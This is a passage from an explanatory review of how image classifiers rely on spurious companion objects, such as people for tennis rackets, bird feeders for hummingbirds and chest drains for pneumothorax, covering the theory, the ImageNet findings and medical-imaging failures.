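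This has several possible explanations, all of them guesses and all consistent with an overall correlation near zero. Two objects can be unrelated across all of COCO but related within one kind of scene. For example, a person in a bathroom may make a visible toothbrush more likely, while people in streets and parks cancel out that correlation in the overall count. The classifier may also have kept associations from ImageNet. For toothbrushes, the grey box over the person could also be a cause.

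A list of objects that often appear together is a poor substitute for testing the classifier, because it would include pairs that the classifier does not depend on and miss some that it does depend on.

### Simple and prominent features

The Bayes account also doesn't explain why the absence of a person would matter much in a clear photograph of a racket, which should leave little doubt about what it shows. Research on how neural networks learn offers reasons why they might still depend on the person.

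In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features. A feature here is any property of the input that helps predict the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. A feature is very simple if one threshold is enough, with all positive examples above it and all negative examples below. It is more complex if positive and negative examples alternate in several bands.

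In one experiment, researchers stacked a small picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a small picture of a car or truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. Four kinds of network reached 100% accuracy by using only the digit. When the researchers randomly swapped the vehicles between images, the networks' outputs hardly changed. When they swapped the digits, performance fell to chance. Difficulty learning the vehicles doesn't explain why the networks ignored them, since one of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

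Networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex ones would make them more accurate. Shah and colleagues built artificial data with one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and many complex features that each predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on all the features relied only on the simple one and reached about 95% accuracy. After the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

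These results show that a network can fail to use a better feature that it is able to learn. Applying them to rackets requires assuming that spurious features are simple, as Shah and colleagues hypothesise. A person is not obviously simpler to recognise than a racket, since people vary in clothing and posture while rackets all have much the same shape. The dependence in COCO is also less extreme, because the classifier still detects 41.2% of rackets when no person is present.

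Size may explain this pair better than simplicity does. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. When two features are correlated, even an ideal classifier may use both, so they calculated how much the ideal classifier would rely on the more available feature and subtracted this from the network's reliance on it.

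They then trained ResNet-18 on artificial images containing a circle and a square. The colour of each shape indicated the class, but not always correctly. The network relied on the larger shape more than the ideal classifier would, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the class more accurately. In simpler tests without images, linear models showed little excess reliance, but adding one nonlinear layer produced it and further layers increased it.

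ResNet-18 is also the network in which Plumb and colleagues found the dependence on people. A player usually covers far more of a photograph than a racket does, so the person may be more available. However, coloured shapes are very different from photographs of tennis, and the circle experiment doesn't require recognising a person.

Networks can also do worse on some groups when no second object is involved. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that simplicity bias can harm a group even when the training data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are more complex for the network. A recall gap could therefore arise partly because images of the target alone are harder to learn.

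### Why a sufficient feature may not be enough

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why a classifier would use a spurious feature when the target's own appearance predicts the label perfectly and is simple to learn. They found two mechanisms in linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold.

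One reason is that training tends to keep the weights small. When a linear classifier is trained for a long time, it tends towards the smallest weights that separate the training examples by a fixed margin. In the researchers' image data, a classifier needed larger weights to fit more examples, presumably because a larger set contains more difficult ones.

Now suppose that a companion agrees with the label in most training images, being present with the target and absent without it. A classifier could use only the target's appearance, but it would then need weights large enough to fit every image. It can use smaller weights if it relies on the companion for the majority and on the target's appearance for the few exceptions. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions by appearance alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the images that way. Nagarajan and colleagues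 proved that the weight $w$ on the companion satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole set, $r = 1$ and the companion gets no positive weight. If they need only 4% of the weight, $r = 0.04$ and $w$ is at least 0.6. The companion counts as +1 when present and −1 when absent, so removing it from a picture of the target lowers the score by at least 1.2. Training guarantees a margin of only 1, so the classifier can miss a target it detected with the companion present.

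The other mechanism comes from the limited length of training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. At the start, all examples have about the same influence, so the frequent combination of target and companion dominates. If the companion agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the images, the early updates to its weight are proportional to $2p - 1$. Later steps can correct this, but they become smaller as the classifier fits the data. The companion's relative influence therefore declines only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving the influence that remains after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

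Nagarajan and colleagues tested this second mechanism on neural networks. They made two copies of each training image and added a spurious mark that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then repeated the images in which it agreed until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition adds no new images to fit, so it leaves the first mechanism unchanged. The networks trained on the repeated images still depended more on the mark. Frequency alone can therefore increase the dependence, even when every image has a counterexample in the training set.

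LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, extend the theory to a small nonlinear network. In their model, the label is positive when two inputs differ and negative when they match, so neither input is informative alone. A third input usually agrees with the label and is much easier to use. The network learns this shortcut first, and the shortcut's influence grows exponentially. Once the shortcut fits most examples well, those examples barely change the weights, and the network hardly learns the true rule.

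Their theorem covers an extreme case in which the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Accuracy then approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the rest. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share of counterexamples stays fixed, the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the shortcut. That would be closer to the racket classifier, which recognises some rackets without people but does much better when people are present.

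Neither theory fits COCO exactly. Both measure the correlation by how often the companion's presence matches the label, and for rackets and people it does in only about 49% of images, because half of COCO shows a person and no racket. The theories also cannot explain toothbrushes and people, which are almost uncorrelated. They fit the 13-pair experiment much better because its training sets contain the target in exactly half the images.

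Other recent work suggests that correlation and ease of learning are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label increases. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses several spurious features at once, which is relevant to frisbees because they appear with both people and dogs. In its simplified model, the statistics of the data and the strength of a feature together determine how fast the network starts to learn that feature.

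Researchers still can't reliably predict which correlations a real network will learn, which *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) describes as an open question. The paper finds that early layers contribute most to representing the spurious feature, while later layers contribute most to losing information about the real one. If this holds for COCO, the racket classifier may detect parts of a lone racket in its early layers and lose that information before the final step.

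### Is it a mistake to use context?

Using people as evidence for rackets improves a classifier's average accuracy as long as new photographs resemble the training data, so one could argue that the classifier is right to do it. Plumb and colleagues accept that removing a dependence may not be worthwhile when one is certain that the data will stay the same.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, give this objection a mathematical basis. They study linear models that predict a number from a real feature and a spurious one, such as a boat and the blue background behind it. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which reduces errors caused by noise in the training data. This penalty is smaller when the weight is spread over two correlated features than when it is all on one. They prove that, under certain conditions, including enough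 training data, the penalty strength that gives the lowest error on new data of the same kind lies in a range where increasing it makes the model rely more on the spurious feature. A blue background helps a model recognise boats as long as most boats in the new pictures have one.

But this defence covers only reliance that improves accuracy. Shah and colleagues' networks lost about 5 points of accuracy on data like their training data, and Hermann and colleagues' networks relied on the larger shape more than was useful. It is hard to say how much of the racket classifier's dependence on people is excessive, because if many rackets in COCO are small or blurred, even an ideal classifier would miss a good number of them when nobody is present.

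More importantly, the data rarely stay the same after deployment. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on choosing the best algorithm for a given problem, includes this change in its definition of a spurious feature. Such a feature adds information about the answer beyond what the real feature provides during training, but adds none after deployment.

A sports shop might photograph its stock on shelves, with no people in any picture, whether it shows rackets or footballs. The absence of people then doesn't change the odds that a picture shows a racket, so the correct multiplier is 1. A classifier that learned COCO's statistics would still multiply the odds by 0.02, which was right for COCO, and would miss many rackets as a result.

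Bombari and Mondelli also give a lower limit on the error this causes. They replace the real feature with an unrelated one, such as a truck in front of the boat's blue background, and measure how strongly the model's output still follows the original label. This measure, $C$, is scaled so that 0 means no reliance on the background. When the real and spurious features no longer go together, the model's average squared error is at least $2 - 2\sqrt{1 - C^2}$. If $C = 0.6$, the error is at least 0.4, compared with 1 for a model that gives the same average answer to every picture.

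## Does the same failure occur in ImageNet and in medical images?

In COCO, researchers can look up the companion object in the labels. In ImageNet and hospital X-rays, they have to identify it first, because ImageNet's single labels don't include it and X-ray labels usually list diagnoses but not tubes. Most of the evidence from ImageNet is about companions that trigger a false detection when the target is absent. In chest X-rays, classifiers miss a dangerous condition when the companion is absent, much as they miss rackets without people.

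### How researchers found the bird feeder

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious objects. They began with the classifier's final step. Their network turns an image $x$ into an embedding $\phi(x)$ of 2,048 numbers. To score a class $k$, such as "hummingbird", it multiplies each number by a weight for that class and adds up the results:

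$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{2048} w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k.$$

Each product $w_{kj}\phi_j(x)$ is a small piece of evidence for or against a hummingbird, but a person can't inspect 2,048 of them for every class. The researchers therefore looked at how these pieces vary together across the training images of hummingbirds. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. One direction might separate hummingbirds at a feeder from hummingbirds elsewhere. The score then becomes

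$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_{l} \alpha_l(x),$$

where $\alpha_l(x)$ is the amount that component $l$ adds to the hummingbird score, relative to the average hummingbird training image, and $c_k$ is the same for every image.

To find out what each component responds to, the researchers did the following for each class:

1. They took the 128 components that vary most. For each one, they started from a plain grey image and changed it within a fixed limit to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible.
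2. They kept the ten components whose resulting pictures the classifier most confidently assigned to the class.
3. A person looked at each picture, at the five training images with the largest $\alpha_l$, and at heat maps of the regions responsible. The person marked the component as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images consistently showed that same thing, and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas off the class object.
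4. A second person checked every component marked as spurious, and the researchers dropped any on which the two disagreed.

On an ordinary network, the first step produces meaningless noise, so the researchers used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. Changes that raise such a network's scores tend to look like real objects. For one hummingbird component, the grey image turned into a bird feeder with no bird.

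Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 322 spurious components in 230 classes. They include graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus leaves for "koala" and the US flag for "flagpole". An earlier search, which led to the Salient ImageNet collection, used looser criteria and reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes. The count therefore depends heavily on the criteria, but both searches found spurious features in a large share of the classes.

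### Testing the companion alone

Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it can make a classifier predict a class when the class object is not in the picture. To test this without editing any images, they searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, for pictures that showed the spurious feature without the class object. They chose 100 spurious features and collected 75 photographs for each. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the feature and not the class object. All 7,500 images in the resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, belong to the spurious-only group in the terms used for COCO.

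Some of these photographs contain another object that ImageNet has a class for. The researchers found that four different networks labelled some pictures of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is also a class. Their network also labelled many pictures of fountains as "fireboat", because both classes contain jets of water and the jets are more common in the fireboat pictures.

A photograph entered Spurious ImageNet only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had already given it the wrong class, so the collection can't show how often classifiers misclassify ordinary photographs of feeders. A smaller test gives a better idea because the researchers didn't use a classifier to select its photographs, ten each of bird feeders, canalside buildings and US flags. The robust ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the building scenes "gondola" and seven of the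 flags "flagpole". The sample is small, but 21 errors in 30 photographs are too many to dismiss as rare accidents.

The researchers score a classifier on Spurious ImageNet by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the hummingbird class, this is the probability that the classifier gives a higher "hummingbird" confidence to a randomly chosen ImageNet test image of a hummingbird than to a randomly chosen picture of a feeder alone. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. They average the AUC over the 100 classes.

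They also propose a correction, SpuFix, which removes whatever the spurious components add to the score:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x), 0\}.$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of components that people marked as spurious for class $k$. The correction needs no retraining or new labels. To apply it to another network, the researchers find the direction in that network's evidence that best follows $\alpha_l$ across the training images. The table gives results for the robust ResNet-50 and some of the strongest networks of the time.

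| Network | Training images | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet first | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| EVA-G | Larger collections first | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8% | 89.8% |

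The robust ResNet-50 looks worst partly because the researchers ranked the photographs by its component values, and so picked the ones most likely to mislead it. SpuFix also helps this network most, for a similar reason. But SpuFix still reduced the errors from 21 to 7 on the 30 photographs that no classifier had selected, which is good evidence that it works beyond Spurious ImageNet.

Pre-training ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, raised its score from 0.803 to 0.910. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the companions, including bird feeders and flags, so a network can learn to tell a feeder from a hummingbird. A network with a high AUC can still make many errors, because AUC is calculated from the network's confidences rather than the labels it assigns. For "quill", whose companion is handwriting, the pre-trained ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 but labelled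 more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting as quills.

### What this implies when the companion is missing

The bird feeder experiment shows that the presence of a feeder affects classifiers' predictions. It does not show that classifiers miss hummingbirds photographed away from feeders, because Spurious ImageNet contains no pictures of hummingbirds.

For the hummingbird class, the absence of a feeder probably has a small effect. Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%. If feeders are rare in the other classes, then by Bayes' rule the absence of a feeder should multiply the odds of a hummingbird by only 0.70 to 0.85. Most hummingbirds in the training images have no feeder beside them, so the classifier has had many examples from which to learn to recognise them alone. Dogs and frisbees in COCO follow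 the same pattern.

The absence of a companion may matter much more when the companion is almost always in the picture, as with the tench, a fish that people usually hold up for the camera. The class "puck" is an even more extreme case. ConvNeXt-L, even after training on the larger ImageNet, labelled all 75 hockey pictures without a puck as "puck". The researchers conclude that the network never learned what a puck looks like, because pucks are tiny or invisible in the training pictures and the players fill the frame. Such a network would presumably miss a puck lying on a table, although nobody tested this.

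ImageNet classifiers may also depend on the player to recognise a racket. For five randomly chosen training images of rackets, the researchers report the robust network's confidence and the contribution of a component that responds to tennis courts and players. The confidence was 0.93 and 0.97 in the two images where this contribution was above average, and 0.38, 0.62 and 0.12 in the three where it was below average. Five images are too few to prove much, but the results are consistent with those from COCO.

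SpuFix would do little for the last three images because it removes a component's contribution only when that contribution is positive, and here the contributions were negative. The classifier's confidence on these images could rise only if the correction lowered the score of a competing class. A correction for false detections can therefore leave the corresponding blindspot defined by absence almost unchanged.

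### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain shows up clearly on an X-ray, but it is a treatment rather than part of the condition, so it is a spurious object for a classifier meant to detect pneumothorax.

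*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a reproduction of CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray classifier. The network was trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain. He then recorded whether a drain was visible in each pneumothorax case in the test set, and the researchers measured performance separately for cases with and without a drain.

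| Measure | With a drain | Without a drain | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Recall, if half the X-rays without pneumothorax raise an alarm | 99% | 85% | 94% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 60% | not reported |

At the threshold in the second row, the network misses 15% of the cases without a drain and 1% of those with one, a recall gap of 14 points. That threshold is impractical in a hospital because it flags half of the patients who have no pneumothorax. The AUC equals the average recall over all possible false-alarm rates, so if both groups share the same X-rays without pneumothorax, the average recall gap is 17 points. The gap must therefore be wider than 14 points at some other thresholds, presumably the stricter ones. The last row is harder to interpret because the share of alarms that are correct also depends on how many cases each group contains.

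Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the test cases had a drain, but their recall figures suggest a lower share. If all three recall figures come from the same threshold, an overall recall of 94% requires about 64% of the cases to have a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,692 cases with a drain and 973 without in the collection's official test set, a similar share of 63%. On any of these figures, patients with a drain are the majority and count for most of the overall score.

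The smaller group matters far more to a hospital. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say the pneumothorax then poses almost no danger. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so a hospital would want the software mainly to catch cases that no one has noticed, and these are the cases without a drain. The system's AUC on these patients is 0.77, much lower than someone who approved it on its overall AUC of 0.87 would expect.

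### Is the drain responsible?

The gap could have other causes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that radiologists often miss small, untreated pneumothoraces because they are subtle, so the cases without a drain may be harder to detect.

The labels could also inflate performance on the other group. ChestX-ray14's labels come from radiologists' written reports, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some images taken after treatment still carry a positive label. If the lung has already re-expanded, the drain may be the only visible sign that the patient had a pneumothorax. On such images, a network that relies on drains scores better than one that uses only the lung.

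*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer et al., 2021) addresses the first objection. The researchers collected 3,062 X-rays, taken at a Munich hospital, of patients lying on their backs, and recorded the size of each pneumothorax and whether the patient had a chest tube. Of the 677 cases affecting one lung, 507 had a tube and 170 did not. Pneumothoraces under 1 cm, the smallest size category, made up 40% of the cases with a tube and 41% of those without. Size therefore can't explain a difference in performance between the two groups.

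The difference was still large. The researchers tested several prototypes, some developed with the medical imaging company Siemens Healthineers. One prototype trained on ChestX-ray14 had an AUC of 0.767 for pneumothorax cases with a tube and 0.601 for those without one, with the same 2,302 X-rays without pneumothorax as negatives for both. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the same 17-point gap with a different network and different patients.

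Rueckel and colleagues also tested whether the same prototype could distinguish patients with an untreated pneumothorax and no tube from patients with a tube but no pneumothorax. It did no better than chance, whatever the size of the pneumothorax. When every patient with a pneumothorax had a tube and no other patient did, its AUC rose as high as 0.856.

Tubes appeared in 75% of the one-sided cases and 13% of the X-rays without pneumothorax. By Bayes' rule, a tube multiplies the odds of a pneumothorax by about 5.9, and its absence multiplies them by about 0.29. Both effects are substantial, as with forks and dining tables in COCO. This helps explain why the prototype makes errors in both directions. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) also lists chest tubes among the common sources of false alarms described in earlier studies.

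The final prototype reduced the gap to 6 points, with an AUC of 0.892 for cases with a tube and 0.831 for those without. Its training data included an expert-checked outline of the collapsed lung's edge for every positive case, which showed the network where the collapse was. The researchers attribute the improvement to these outlines, but more than half of the training images came from hospitals rather than from ChestX-ray14, so the new images may also have contributed.

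*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022) reports the same weakness in CheXNet, which performed poorly on cases without tubes at every size of pneumothorax and improved notably as the share of cases with tubes increased.

None of these teams ran the equivalent of SPIRE's test, which would be to erase the drain from an X-ray and test the network on the edited copy. But the gap remains among pneumothoraxes of similar size, and tubes also mislead the network when there is no pneumothorax. Dependence on the drain is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the gap.

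Drains can also make a classifier's failure look like a difference between the sexes. Earlier studies had found that classifiers detect pneumothorax less well in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a clear difference between men and women when the share of patients with drains differed by sex, and no significant difference when the shares were balanced. An audit by sex alone would have found a real gap but missed that drains accounted for a large part of it.

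### Chest drains in studies from 2025 and 2026

The problem also occurs in newer networks. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text. They used a score based on precision and recall, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on images with drains than on images without them. The exception, CXR-CLIP, did no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in another collection of X-rays, so it probably had little performance to lose.

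Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller difference in MedCLIP, one of the same six models. They kept its image network fixed and trained a simple classifier on the embeddings. The AUC was 0.840 for X-rays with a drain and 0.812 for those without.

This result doesn't rule out heavy reliance on drains. Pedersen and colleagues apparently divided the X-rays without pneumothorax by drain as well, so every image in one group shows a drain and no image in the other does. Within either group, a drain can't help a classifier separate images with pneumothorax from those without it. A classifier that relies heavily on drains could therefore have similar AUCs in both groups and still give untreated patients much lower scores than treated ones. Comparing both kinds of pneumothorax with the same set of X-rays without pneumothorax, as Rueckel and colleagues did, would reveal this difference in scores.

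Uncertain labels make the new results harder to interpret. People marked the drains in the pneumothorax cases, but a classifier labeled all the other X-rays. It labeled 46% of them as having a drain, which is surprisingly high compared with the 13% that had tubes in the Munich hospital. It also missed some drains. Pedersen and colleagues looked closely at five unusual images and found a drain in three that were labeled "no drain".

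Drains are easy to detect in some collections. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* describes a 2026 drain detector that found every drain in its test set and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. Training took 30 minutes on one graphics card. This fits the idea that networks rely on features that are easy to extract. But the detector's training and test images came from a collection that labels drains only in patients with pneumothorax. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a detector for another collection, CheXpert, that reached an AUC of only 0.84 on 60 test images. The researchers kept only the images on which this detector was most confident.

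Errors in detecting drains are a particular problem for a group defined by absence. A person can confirm that a drain is present by pointing to it, but must check the whole image to confirm that there is none. Every drain that the detector misses puts a treated patient in the "no drain" group. If the classifier performs better on treated cases, this will usually make the performance gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

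There is less evidence on commercial systems. Harrison.ai, which develops software for reading medical images, published a study on its website titled *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*. The network had an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which the trapped air builds up pressure. The study found no subgroup in which the network performed meaningfully worse than it did overall, but counted only AUC differences above 0.05 as clinically significant. These results are much better than those of the networks trained on ChestX-ray14. However, the headline results do not give separate figures for patients with and without a drain, and a company's test of its own kind of product needs independent confirmation.

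### Ink on the skin

In 2019, Winkler and colleagues tested how the surgical ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions affects a network that distinguishes benign moles from melanoma. According to *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, markings on the nearby skin led the network to rate several benign moles as more suspicious, and its specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly identifies as benign, dropped significantly. This means more false alarms and perhaps more unnecessary biopsies.

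The network fails on benign moles with ink beside them, so the presence of ink defines this blindspot. In the terms used for COCO, the lower specificity corresponds to a hallucination gap. A network trained on pictures in which most melanomas had markings could well miss the unmarked ones, but a drop in specificity is not evidence of that. Testing it would require comparing the network's recall on melanomas with and without ink.

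Ink markings are a bigger problem for some tasks than for others. The study that summarises Winkler and colleagues' result trained a network to distinguish melanomas that had spread into deeper skin from those that had not. It did not exclude photographs with markings, which its researchers considered less of a concern because every lesion was a melanoma that needed removal. They still saw a theoretical risk that doctors might mark the thicker, more suspicious melanomas differently, in which case the ink would again partly indicate the correct class.

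### Which group fails in each case

The table lists the main cases so far. For a missed target, we ask whether the companion is present or absent in images that contain the target. For a false detection, we ask whether the companion is present in images without the target.

| Images | Target | Companion | Group that fails | Error | Defined by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Tennis racket | Person | Rackets without people | Missed | Absence |
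| COCO | Tie | Cat | Ties with cats | Missed | Presence |
| ImageNet | Hummingbird | Bird feeder | Feeders with no hummingbird | False detection | Presence |
| ImageNet | Fireboat | Water jet | Fountains with water jets | False detection | Presence |
| Chest X-rays | Pneumothorax | Chest drain | Pneumothorax without a drain | Missed | Absence |
| Chest X-rays | Pneumothorax | Chest drain | Drains with no pneumothorax | False detection | Presence |
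| Skin photographs | Melanoma | Surgical ink | Benign moles with ink | False detection | Presence |

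## Is the missing object really the cause?

A classifier may do worse on "cups without dining tables" for reasons unrelated to the missing table. For example, the cups in those pictures could be smaller. The cause matters when choosing a fix, because training on more cups without tables won't help much if the cups are only a few pixels wide, and sharper images won't help if the classifier depends on the table.

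In an appendix to their paper on blindspot discovery, Plumb and colleagues re-examined blindspots from earlier studies, several of them defined by absence. For each class, they plotted the images so that those with similar embeddings lay close together, coloured each image by the classifier's confidence, and looked at the images in the low-confidence regions. In several cases, these images suggested a cause other than the missing object.

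### The tench without hands

According to Plumb and colleagues, Hohman and colleagues (2019) found that an ImageNet classifier used the hands holding a tench to detect the fish. This implies a blindspot for tench without people holding them. On the map, however, the classifier did about as well on tench in a net as on tench in someone's hands, and its confidence fell only for tench underwater. Plumb and colleagues checked this with 40 new photographs of each kind from Google Images. The classifier was right on all 40 tench held by people, 39 of the 40 in a net and 35 of the 40 underwater.

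"Without people" therefore looks too broad, because it includes the fish in nets, which the classifier almost always recognises. But the groups are small, and Plumb and colleagues report no significance test. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this extreme if the classifier were equally accurate on both groups:

| Comparison | Correct answers | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
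| Held by people and underwater | 40/40 and 35/40 | 0.055 |
| In a net and underwater | 39/40 and 35/40 | 0.20 |
| Held by people and all others | 40/40 and 74/80 | 0.18 |
| Underwater and all others | 35/40 and 79/80 | 0.015 |

The difference between held and underwater fish is weak evidence, though it looks striking at first. The last row is stronger evidence, and the map had suggested that comparison before anyone collected the new photographs. It supports "tench underwater" as the better description of the blindspot. The second row is more useful for finding the cause, since people aren't holding the fish in either group, but a difference of four errors could easily be chance. With twice as many photographs and the same accuracies, the p-value in the first row would be about 0.001.

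Larger samples would still leave the cause uncertain, because underwater pictures differ in light, colour and the fish's posture as well as lacking hands. The results also don't show that Hohman and colleagues were wrong. A classifier can use hands as evidence and still recognise nearly every tench without them if the fish is clear enough.

### Objects too small to recognise

Plumb and colleagues noticed that cups fill more of the image in pictures with dining tables than in pictures of sports stadiums. Classifiers usually shrink photographs before processing them, often to a width of 224 pixels. At that size, a cup that was 20 pixels wide in a 640-pixel-wide photograph is only 7 pixels wide, and a classifier might miss it even on a dining table. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the context, the shrinking or a limitation of the network.

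They raise the same doubt about "ties with buses", another group on which the classifier does badly. The tie often belongs to the bus driver and is tiny, but someone working only from the labels could conclude that the classifier treats a bus as evidence against a tie, as it does a cat. The driver is also a person, so the classifier can miss the tie in these pictures even though they contain a person, as pictures of ties usually do.

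Size is fairly easy to check in COCO because the outlines give each object's area. One can compare cups on tables with equally large cups in images without tables and see how much of the recall gap remains. Rueckel and colleagues made a similar check, confirming that collapsed lungs with and without a chest tube were about the same size. Matching only works if the sizes overlap, and it can't account for anything nobody has measured, such as blur or viewing angle.

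### The player or the baseball field

Plumb and colleagues re-examined baseball gloves and people, the pair with the highest bias ratio in Singh and colleagues' ranking. The map showed low confidence for gloves without people. But confidence was also low for gloves with people away from a baseball field, and for black-and-white pictures of baseball teams, so a person in the picture is evidently not enough to make the model confident.

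The two explanations are hard to separate because a glove without a person is probably also away from a field, perhaps on a shelf or a bed. COCO labels people but not baseball fields, so an analysis based only on its labels would attribute the whole effect to the person. A better comparison would use four groups of photographs: a glove with a player on a field, with a person elsewhere, alone on a field, and alone elsewhere. If the classifier relies on the field rather than the person, it should do well on gloves alone on a field.

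The field can't be the full explanation either. Plumb and colleagues found that almost all the pictures surrounding the low-confidence region were taken on baseball fields, yet the classifier was less confident about these too.

A blindspot described by what is missing can also have a different cause. Singla and colleagues (2021) reported that a classifier did worse on tiger cats when the picture was not a close-up of the face. Plumb and colleagues could not find this blindspot on their two-dimensional map, which instead showed low confidence for grey tiger cats indoors. This doesn't refute the original finding, since a two-dimensional map can hide a real pattern.

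### Wrong labels and hidden subgroups

Some apparent failures are labelling errors. The map of tench contained a group of mislabelled images on which the classifier's average confidence was 10%, compared with 84% for tench underwater. A picture labelled "tench" that contains no tench also has nobody holding one, so it counts as a missed "tench without people". If 5% of a group's labels are wrong in this way, even a perfect classifier will appear to miss 5% of the targets.

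Ambiguous labels can have the same effect. For the ImageNet class "library", the classifier did worse on pictures of a single bookshelf than on pictures that also showed people or more shelves. But ImageNet has a separate class, "bookcase", which may be the better label for a single bookshelf, so the worse performance may come from the labels rather than from dependence on context.

A subgroup can also account for an entire recall gap. Cats appear in about a fifth of COCO's tie images without people. Suppose a classifier misses every tie on a cat and finds 90% of all other ties, whether or not a person is present. Its recall is then 90% on ties with people and 0.8 × 90 = 72% on ties without people, an 18-point gap even though the absence of a person has no effect.

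Removing the cat pictures from the comparison would expose the mistake, but this is possible only because COCO labels cats. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that in their own COCO experiments, a classifier may seem to have learned the blindspot they intended when a smaller, unlabeled group within it causes the poor performance.

### Is rarity enough?

Plumb and colleagues have some evidence against the idea that the classifier fails on rackets without people simply because its training data contained so few of them. They trained a classifier to detect whether a square is present in artificial images of squares, circles, rectangles and text. They left some groups of images out of training entirely, each defined by a combination of features, such as a striped orange square on a speckled background with text.

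Leaving certain combinations out of the training images produced the intended blindspots in none of 50 set-ups. The classifiers' recall was not significantly worse on the combinations they had never seen. Keeping those images in training but giving all of them the wrong label produced the intended blindspots every time.

Rarity alone therefore did not cause failure here. But these images differ from COCO because leaving out one combination creates almost no correlation between the square and any other object. Each feature has two values that are about equally common, so a group defined by a square and four other features contains roughly one in 16 of the images with a square. If a circle is one of those features, leaving the group out lowers the share of images with a square that also have a circle from 50% to about 47%. A circle then multiplies the odds of a square by 0.93, whereas in COCO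 the absence of a person multiplies the odds of a racket by about 0.02.

Few COCO images show a racket without a person, and the person is also a strong statistical cue for the racket. The experiment tests the shortage of examples without the cue. It also uses a plain square, which is much easier to recognise than a small or blurred racket.

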